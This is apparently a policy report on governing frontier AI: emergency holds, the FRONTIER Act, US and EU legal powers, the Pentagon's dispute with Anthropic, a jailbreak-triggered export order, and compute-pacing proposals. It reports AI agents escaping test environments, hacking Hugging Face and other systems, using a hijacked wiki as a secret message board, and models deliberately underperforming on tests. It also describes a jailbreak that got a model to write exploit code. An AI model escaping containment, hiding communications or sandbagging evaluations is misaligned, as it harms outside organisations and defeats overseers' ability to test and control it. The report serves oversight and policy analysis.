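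A short hold can be worthwhile at a much lower probability of danger than a ban, because it gives the government time to learn more. Suppose officials hold all 140 models and run a second test that is as accurate as the first and whose errors are independent of the first test's. It flags about 40 of the 45 dangerous models and about 10 of the 95 safe ones. Each of the 50 models that failed twice has an 81% chance of being dangerous, which would satisfy the civil standard. The other 90 can go on sale, each with a 5% chance of being dangerous, the same as for any new model before testing.

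If releasing a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of damage, the second test prevents an average of about $2.9 billion of damage for each model held. A 45-day hold that costs a developer and its customers $500 million is therefore well worth it, before counting the cost of keeping the twice-failed models off the market. This result depends on the second test being independent of the first. A model that deliberately did badly on one test of its abilities might do the same on the next, and a second test adds little if it misses the same things as the first.

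It also depends on how common dangerous models are, which nobody knows.

| Chance of danger before testing | After one failed test | After two failed tests | After one passed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 45% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 32% | 81% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 69% | 95% | 2.7% |

After seeing the same failed test, one official could put the chance of danger at 8% and another at 69%, because they held different beliefs beforehand. A legal standard determines which of them gets to act, but it doesn't settle their disagreement.

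The last column shows why the burden of proof matters. At a starting chance of 5%, a model that passes still has a 0.6% chance of being dangerous. A government that had to prove danger couldn't act against this model, but a developer that had to prove the chance was below one in 1,000 would fail too, even though its model passed the test. The FAA requires the manufacturer to show that its aircraft is safe. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would put the burden on the Secretary of Commerce, who would have to justify an emergency order if the developer asked for a hearing. That makes sense for a law under which models are legal unless somebody stops them, but it isn't the system Amodei described when he compared AI with aircraft.

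Legislators also have to specify what the government must prove. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of large-scale harm, and an imminent one as "present or impending". The Secretary would therefore have to show only that the risk of a catastrophe was real, not that a catastrophe was more likely than not. One lawyer could argue that a 32% chance of releasing a dangerous model is a material risk, so the government need only prove that the test was sound, while another could argue that it must first prove that the model is dangerous. The outcome might depend on which reading the judge preferred. Legislators could avoid this dispute by putting a number in the statute, or a rule that a failed test justifies a short hold. The Act requires the Secretary to apply any official testing methods that exist and attach the results to the finding.

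Anthropic's draft bill would also require the court to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the court could hardly ignore that harm, since it would already have found an imminent catastrophic risk. Still, a judge who doubted the evidence would be required to weigh only one of the two harms. In the example above, the judge would have to count the $500 million cost of the hold but could decide whether to count the $2.9 billion.

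### How a stop ends

A company that has been wrongly stopped needs a way to get the order lifted, but a dangerous model may still be dangerous when an order expires. The FRONTIER Act tries to deal with both problems. The Secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting 45 days, on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it by making a fresh finding. Each order would have to state what the developer must do to end it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer had done so. The developer could also ask for a quick hearing and appeal to the federal courts in Washington.

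An order would normally cover modified versions of a blocked model, so a developer couldn't escape it by slightly retraining and renaming the model. Each violation would carry a fine of up to $10 million per day. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year, or about $27 million a day, might be able to afford one such fine, but deliberate violations would also be a crime.

Expiry dates work well for a first hold, when officials are probably wrong more often than right. They work less well for a model that has failed two independent tests, because the company could release it without having fixed anything if officials were slow or distracted on day 90. Congress could require the government to justify the first 45 days and, after a second failure, require the developer to show that the model is safe.

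Anthropic's framework suggests that a provisional stop should lapse unless a court upholds it within a set period. The company apparently considers this important. According to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, disagreements with Anthropic delayed an AI bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing. Anthropic wanted companies to disclose risks publicly, but objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to obtain injunctions. A company can reasonably fear a power with no end date, and it also stands to lose more from such a power than almost anyone else.

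### Before training, before internal use or before release

Most of these arrangements concentrate on release, which may be the wrong moment to check AI, even if it suits consumer products. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. It said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others thought training should stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

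If a company kept a model internal, OpenAI's compulsory evaluation would never take place. A strict check before release could make matters worse, because a company that expected its model to fail could keep it and use it to speed up its own research. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

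Unreleased models have already harmed outsiders. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI later admitted that its agents had also taken over a German wiki to use as a secret message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, and entered a non-public part of Australia's Medicare system. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own. OpenAI's blueprint would require companies to report serious incidents "involving deployed models", which could exclude cases like these.

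The earlier officials decide, the less evidence they have. Before training, they can look only at the developer's plans, its forecasts and its previous models. Suppose that such a review would identify 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 30% of safe ones. If 5% of models are dangerous, only 9.5% of the models it flagged would be dangerous. That probability is usually too low to justify a ban, but it could justify requiring better security, closer monitoring or an embedded evaluator before training began. These conditions cost much less than halting training, and the company would probably need them anyway if the model turned out as expected.

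Checking a model before internal use allows real tests, and it comes before thousands of copies start work on the company's own code and computers. But "internal use" is hard to define, because developers run unfinished versions of a model throughout training to check its progress. Several of the incidents above began during tests, and an examiner also has to run the model to find out whether it is safe. The rule therefore has to start with containment, by requiring developers to test new models on computers that can't reach the internet or other companies' systems. After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed to add containment language to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Hashim is otherwise very critical of Anthropic's draft, but says its provisions on containment failures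 and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

The law can require different risks to be assessed at different times. The risk that a model might escape or sabotage its developer's work needs assessing before employees start relying on it, while the risk that it would help a stranger build a weapon matters mostly before strangers can use it. OpenAI's blueprint partly takes this approach by recommending periodic outside assessments of internal models and of progress towards recursive self-improvement, although the results would only inform policymakers.

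The FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers development and internal use as well as release, which makes it the broadest of the six on this point. But the Secretary could use that power only after learning of an imminent danger, and no rule would require an evaluator to examine each model before employees began to use it. A verifier with access to the company's records might notice the danger in time. If it didn't, the Secretary would probably first hear of the model from an incident report.

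## The legal powers governments already hold and how they have been used

While Congress debated AI bills, the US government used older laws against an AI company twice within four months. Legislators wrote those laws with arms factories, foreign saboteurs and wartime shortages in mind. Because the laws already existed, officials could act within hours, but the powers they used often didn't fit the danger.

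| Power | What it permits | What sets it off | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Putting government orders ahead of other customers', allocating scarce supplies, demanding information | The president considers it necessary for national defence | No power to seize a company |
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Requiring a licence before foreigners receive a product or technology | The Commerce Department sees a national security or foreign policy need | Published information is exempt, and purely domestic sales to Americans are mostly out of reach |
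| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Freezing or forbidding dealings in which foreigners have an interest | The president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | "Informational materials" are exempt |
| Supply-chain laws (2010 and 2018) | Excluding a supplier from sensitive government systems | Officials find that somebody could sabotage or manipulate the product | They cover government purchasing, not sales to the public |
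| Taking of property | Acquiring a company's assets for public use | A law authorises it | The owner must receive fair compensation |

### Making a company supply the government

Under the Defense Production Act, the government can place a "rated" order, which a company must fill before its other orders. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The act also protects companies from some antitrust claims when they follow a government-sponsored voluntary agreement, which partly addresses Sacks's complaint about cartels.

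President Biden's 2023 order relied on the act's information-gathering power to require AI developers to report safety tests and large computing clusters, as The Cairo Review points out. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order. Critics doubted that a power to study the defence industry could justify permanent reporting on a commercial product, and no court settled the matter.

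It is also unclear whether the government can use the act to remove a product's safety limits. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a rated order if the buyer won't accept the company's usual terms of sale, or if the company doesn't supply the item. An AI company could argue that it has never sold a model without usage limits. Officials could reply that a supplier's terms should not override national defence. Until a court decides, the government may gain more from threatening to use the act than from using it.

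### Controlling what foreigners can use

Export controls can apply to work done inside an American laboratory. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, the law treats that as an export to the employee's country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule first, and Congress has exempted most such decisions from the ordinary procedures for challenging an agency in court.

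Export controls are legally awkward to apply to an AI service, because the customer receives only the model's answers, while the weights stay on the company's computers. Earlier Commerce Department guidance treated renting remote computing power as a service, not an export. The Biden administration wrote a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

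Emergency economic powers are broader, but they also require a foreign connection. In 2020 President Trump used them to try to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. Federal judges blocked the ban, partly because Congress had exempted informational materials such as films and photographs. An AI company would probably argue that the exemption covers its model's answers. The government could use these powers with less legal risk to stop a foreign investor or a hostile state's laboratory from dealing with American companies.

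### Paying for property, and the steel mills

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation", normally market value, when it takes private property. Investors recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, roughly a seventh of annual federal spending (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Forbidding a dangerous use of property costs the government far less than taking it. In the 1970s a company built a plant in South Carolina to recover plutonium from used nuclear fuel, and the government then decided for security reasons not to let such plants operate. A federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that the government owed the company nothing for the lost use. Courts might well treat a ban on running a dangerous AI model the same way. Trade secrets have more protection. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that the government may owe compensation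 if it discloses secrets it had promised to keep, so it would be less likely to owe a lab compensation for inspecting its training methods than for passing them to a competitor.

A president who has the money to take over a company also needs the legal authority to do it. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running because steelworkers were about to strike. He did not rely on any statute, and Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents such a power five years earlier. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. He returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

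American courts still use the test that Justice Robert Jackson set out in that case. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. When Congress has been silent, the president's power depends on the circumstances. A president who seized an AI lab without a new law would be in much the same position as Truman, and perhaps a worse one, because the Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property and Congress let it lapse in 1953. But a president who can describe a safety measure as an export control or a purchasing decision can claim that Congress has already approved it, which gives officials a strong reason to interpret an old statute broadly before asking for a new one.

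### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) is the best public account of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

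In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile because they treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

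Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some agencies up to six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and on 3 March he signed a formal designation. The following morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the draft contract.

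The Pentagon's best argument is that an army can't depend on a supplier that might interfere with its operations. Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders told officials that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic said the Pentagon had misunderstood, and Amodei assured officials that the company did not object to that use. Thayer (2026) defended the designation in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful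 military uses creates "operational uncertainty".

That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which Amodei had offered to help it do. It doesn't explain why a company that makes army boots should be forbidden to use Claude for its accounts.

### Two laws, two results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws with different definitions, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March.

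| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or subvert a national security system | Also manipulate a product so that it stops working |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |

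In San Francisco, Lin found that Anthropic could not view, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Only the contract limited the model's use. Nothing in the record showed that officials had considered a milder measure. A few weeks after the designation, several agencies were discussing or starting work with Anthropic's Mythos model. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

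The appeals court in Washington didn't dispute Lin's reading of the 2010 law, but held that the 2018 law requires no bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic might be unable to change a model once it is installed, but it shapes how each new version behaves, and the Pentagon will need new versions. The majority also found no retaliation, reasoning that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant the law to cover deceptive acts of subversion, not a supplier that openly enforces its own conditions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

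On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the designation under the 2018 law stands. Its practical effect is probably close to what MeriTalk described after interim rulings in April, when contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and civilian agencies could keep working with the company.

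This case should trouble anyone who wants public control of AI for the sake of safety. The government used its power to remove two safety limits, and it acted because a company refused to sign, not because there was evidence that a model was dangerous. People who believe that elected governments should have the final say over AI can't easily object to officials overruling a company. They can better object that Congress had never decided whether the military may use AI for autonomous killing or mass surveillance, which left the Secretary of War and a private supplier to settle the question in a contract.

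### Eighteen days in June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while only selected partners could use Mythos 5. That Friday, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026), the order was the first export control on specific AI models.

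Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials told the company separately that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The Commerce Department did not immediately answer questions from the Associated Press, whose report ABC News published as *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

A report from Amazon seems to have prompted the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon had conflicting interests in reporting this, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models, but also develops models of its own. People had first suspected a jailbreak that a well-known user posted on X on 10 June, which Stanciuc (2026) linked to the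 order in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*.

Anthropic objected that it had found the same vulnerabilities with weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It said every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit. A group of leading cybersecurity experts also argued that weaker models had the same problem, Cybersecurity Dive reported. If they are right, the order removed a popular product but left the ability that worried officials available in other models. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

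The government gave little explanation for the hold, so its case is easy to underrate. Anthropic had said that Fable 5 could cause serious damage without its safeguards, and three days after the launch a credible company reported a way around them. Officials couldn't know immediately whether the flaw was narrow. A short hold is meant for that kind of uncertainty, and this one was much shorter than the 45 days in the FRONTIER Act. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, thought Anthropic had brought the hold on itself by advertising its models as if they were weapons until officials believed it.

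Others suspected that the order was revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy for the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether it was a legal attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". The quick settlement is some evidence against revenge. But Trump publicly called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" in February, so his government will struggle to convince people that a later order against the company is purely technical.

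On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies (Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, the government's testers at CAISI agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that good, either the order was unnecessary or CAISI should have tested them before the order went out.

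### The order as a trigger

The Commerce Department's June order lacked most of the parts of a trigger. Its indicator appears to have been a successful jailbreak, but nobody had announced beforehand that a jailbreak would lead to a ban. The executive order of 2 June had given agencies 60 days to develop a test of cyber capability, and the department issued its own order on day ten.

There was no threshold either. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make a model immune to every jailbreak, so a rule against any jailbreak would be a rule against releasing models. After the episode, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, began drafting a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It would score four things:

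1. How much the jailbreak adds to what people can already do with other tools.
2. How many kinds of attack it helps with.
3. How little effort it takes to turn it into an attack.
4. How easily other people could find it.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two criteria. A jailbreak that let any user attack power grids with a single prompt would score high on nearly all of them. The scale is sensible, but the companies drafting it also sell or host the models it would apply to, so a government that adopted it would need to set the scores and the cut-off itself.

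The Commerce Department issued the order, but it is unclear who judged the evidence. Amazon alerted the government, and Anthropic later negotiated with both the White House and the Commerce Department. The Cairo Review infers that intelligence agencies, probably including the NSA, were also involved, though no official has confirmed this. It also suggests cloud companies may become informal regulators, because they host the models and can see problems early. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", CyberScoop reported. That sounds like a licensing decision, although the executive order issued earlier that month expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

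Officials barred foreigners from access because the law they used, export control, deals with foreigners, but a jailbreak is as useful to a criminal in Ohio as to one in Romania. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, the American criminal would have kept access while a British hospital's security team lost it. The order did have one advantage over proposals that apply only to public release, because it covered Anthropic's foreign staff and so restricted some use inside the company.

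The government published no conditions for ending the ban. Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments are useful, and Anthropic says they build partly on earlier cooperation. But outsiders can't tell whether the company had to make them to get Fable 5 back. A company bargaining for its main product might agree to demands that have little to do with safety.

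### The EU's written powers

The European Union is only now starting to use the powers over AI that it gave its officials earlier. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). For a company with an annual turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion.

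Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask a company for documents. If the documents don't show whether the company is following the law, or if a panel of independent scientists warns of a serious risk, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can demand access to the source code. If the tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern", it can require better safeguards. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may accept binding promises from the company instead of ordering these measures.

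Under this law, the Commission would have had to give Anthropic the exact grounds for a restriction and normally at least ten working days to respond, though it may act first in an emergency. Anthropic could then have challenged the restriction in the EU's courts. These protections make abuse harder, but they would also have made it difficult to act on a Friday afternoon. The Commission still has considerable discretion, because it may withdraw a model whenever that is "necessary and appropriate", and the act sets no expiry date for a restriction. The act also excludes military and national security uses, so it would not have helped settle a dispute like the Pentagon's.

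### Does a failed experiment count as research?

The Commission's first big test is the case of the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

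Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover such tests. The act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Legislators had a good reason for this, because researchers who had to satisfy a regulator before every experiment would run fewer, including fewer on safety.

The Commission could reply that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the agents attacked real companies' computers. The companies could answer that real-world testing means a planned trial outside the laboratory, and that they had meant to keep the agents inside. The Commission could also argue that the act requires makers of the most capable models to manage serious risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. This second argument is stronger if the escaped agents ran on a model already on sale in Europe than if they ran on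 one that no customer had ever used.

The companies' reading is legally plausible, but it would exempt the stage at which the worst incidents so far have happened. If the companies are right, the Commission could not use the AI Act to demand the logs of an experiment that had taken over a German website, even though it could take a chatbot off the market in 27 countries. Prosecutors could still treat a break-in as an ordinary computer crime, but they would have to show that somebody intended it, which is difficult when it was carried out by a large group of AI agents that nobody told to attack.

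## Government control over the pace of AI development

The US government's two actions against Anthropic in 2026 restricted who could buy or use its models but did not limit how quickly the company could build stronger ones. Under pacing, the state would limit how fast AI models' capabilities could rise, while the companies building them would stay in private hands and keep selling their products.

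### What the open letter asks

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training and that it might "have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). By 2 August it had 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

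The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical tools and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted governments to prepare ways of slowing down but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. This made the letter easy to sign, even for people whose employers were racing each other.

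It also left the meaning of "pacing" open. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what the word means, so opponents attack policies that supporters don't want and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive. IFP suggests a definition in which officials would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous, and at what level. If a company crossed that threshold, officials would give it incentives to move chips and staff to serving customers or to safety work. Under this definition, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

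### A temporary halt

The AI Futures Project published more specific options in August. Lifland and colleagues propose starting with the simplest and moving to harder ones as officials gain experience, ending with the monthly risk ceiling.

The simplest option is to temporarily halt all improvement of frontier models, including unreleased ones. The government could require each company to use all its computing power to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training or experiments. Lifland and colleagues see the halt as a stopgap until inspectors can enforce milder limits.

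An inspector could add up the chips a company owns or rents and compare them with the computing power its customers' requests need. A large gap would suggest hidden training. The company could evade the rule by renting chips through another firm, or by paying a friendly start-up to pose as a customer and run experiments for it. Lifland (2026) says in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that unmonitored chips let companies get around almost any limit on AI research. Researchers could also keep inventing better training methods on paper, to use once the halt ended.

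### Fixed shares of computing power

Under the next option, a company would have to use at least 70% of its computing power for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. This would leave at most 5% for making its models more capable.

Publication makes the safety share easier to enforce, because inspectors don't have to decide whether each experiment is really about safety. A company that used this share to improve its models would have to give the results to its competitors. But if companies had to publish everything, they would keep their best methods out of safety experiments, making the experiments less useful. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a share of about 5%, let companies withhold some code, and raise the share once the arrangement produced useful safety work.

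A government could slow AI research by limiting the share of computing power that a company uses to improve its models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 66% of its computing power this way. In the formula that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If the government cuts the company's research share to 20% and the same people keep working, progress falls to (20/66)^0.45, or 58%, of its former speed. If AI agents do all the research, progress falls to 30%, because the agents need chips too and labour therefore falls as much as research compute.

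| Share left for improving models | Months to make a year's progress, if people do the research | If AI agents do it |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 12 | 12 |
| 20% | 21 | 40 |
| 10% | 28 | 79 |
| 5% | 38 | 158 |

The 10% row may be the most realistic for the August proposal. Lifland and colleagues assume that what companies learn from safety research would help their models as much as another 5% of computing power would.

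A cap set at a fixed share of computing power also gets weaker over time. If the company's total computing power doubles every year, then in about 21 months 20% of it will equal 66% of today's total. Officials would have to keep measuring capabilities and lower the share if models still improved too fast. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year, which they think would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

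*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes checking the shares by having companies log every job on their chips, including who ran it, on which model and with what data, and having auditors verify the totals. A company could label research as customer service. It could also train new models on its customers' conversations, so the proposal counts conversations used this way as research. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, auditors could enforce a 20% cap reasonably well, but not a 5% one.

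A lab can give safety research more chips without taking them from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that takes them from its customers, within a limit on how much service the customers may lose. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research did at most one percentage point better. The AI Futures Project would give customers more computing power, but Gan's result suggests that some of that power would reduce the risk if it went to safety research. The result is not a case against slowing AI development as well, because the remaining risk is still 51%.

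### Old models for new research

A government could instead let a company keep all its chips but restrict its use of new models for AI research. Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could do or assist with this research. The company could still sell a new model at once, so the public would have it before the company's own researchers could use it to build a successor. The rule would also give people more time before a new model could sabotage AI research.

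Auditors would read records of what the company's models did and decide whether the work counted as AI research. Some cases would be hard to classify, such as a model writing ordinary software that the research team then uses. Exemptions for testing and safety work would give companies an obvious excuse for doing other AI research, and Lifland and colleagues would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

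A reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal pointed out that it is hard to say when training ends. A company could declare a model finished and keep adjusting it for nine months. It could also train an old model on a new model's answers and claim that this did not make the old model new.

A California bill, SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December, is a partial answer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of its co-sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27*. From April 2027, the bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers use for frontier research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. The waiting period would start when the company last changed the model's weights, so any further training would restart it, including retraining to fix a safety flaw. This would give the company a reason to leave the flaw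 unfixed.

Combining a cap on AI R&D compute with a deployment delay makes sense because they have their main effects at different times. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect a cap to slow research immediately and a delay to matter more in the long run.

### Amodei's speed limit

On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for laws on companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, give the details:

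1. Companies would assess a model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release.
3. Embedded evaluators would check the companies' safety practices.
4. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.
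5. An agency could stop a company from training or using models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

In September, Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for research. Parekh explains that he now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh describes testing combined with thresholds as close to a licence to train, which could stop a model even if no catastrophe was imminent. This differs considerably from Anthropic's draft bill, which required an imminent risk. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says that complying with safety rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The position on lawsuits answers Sacks's complaint that companies want official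 approval as a defence in court.

A waiting period slows a company more when AI is speeding up research faster. Suppose each new model helps researchers more than the last, so that research speed doubles every 12 months. A 60-day wait keeps a company's best research model 60 days behind, so the company works at 2^(−2/12), or 89%, of full speed. If research speed doubles every three months, the same wait cuts the company to 63% of full speed.

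| Wait | Research speed doubles every 12 months | Doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 97% of full speed | 90% |
| 60 days | 89% | 63% |
| 90 days | 84% | 50% |
| 9 months | 59% | 13% |

Waiting periods therefore have little downside unless recursive self-improvement takes off, so people who doubt this will happen have less reason to object. Slower research also delays the next model, an effect the table leaves out.

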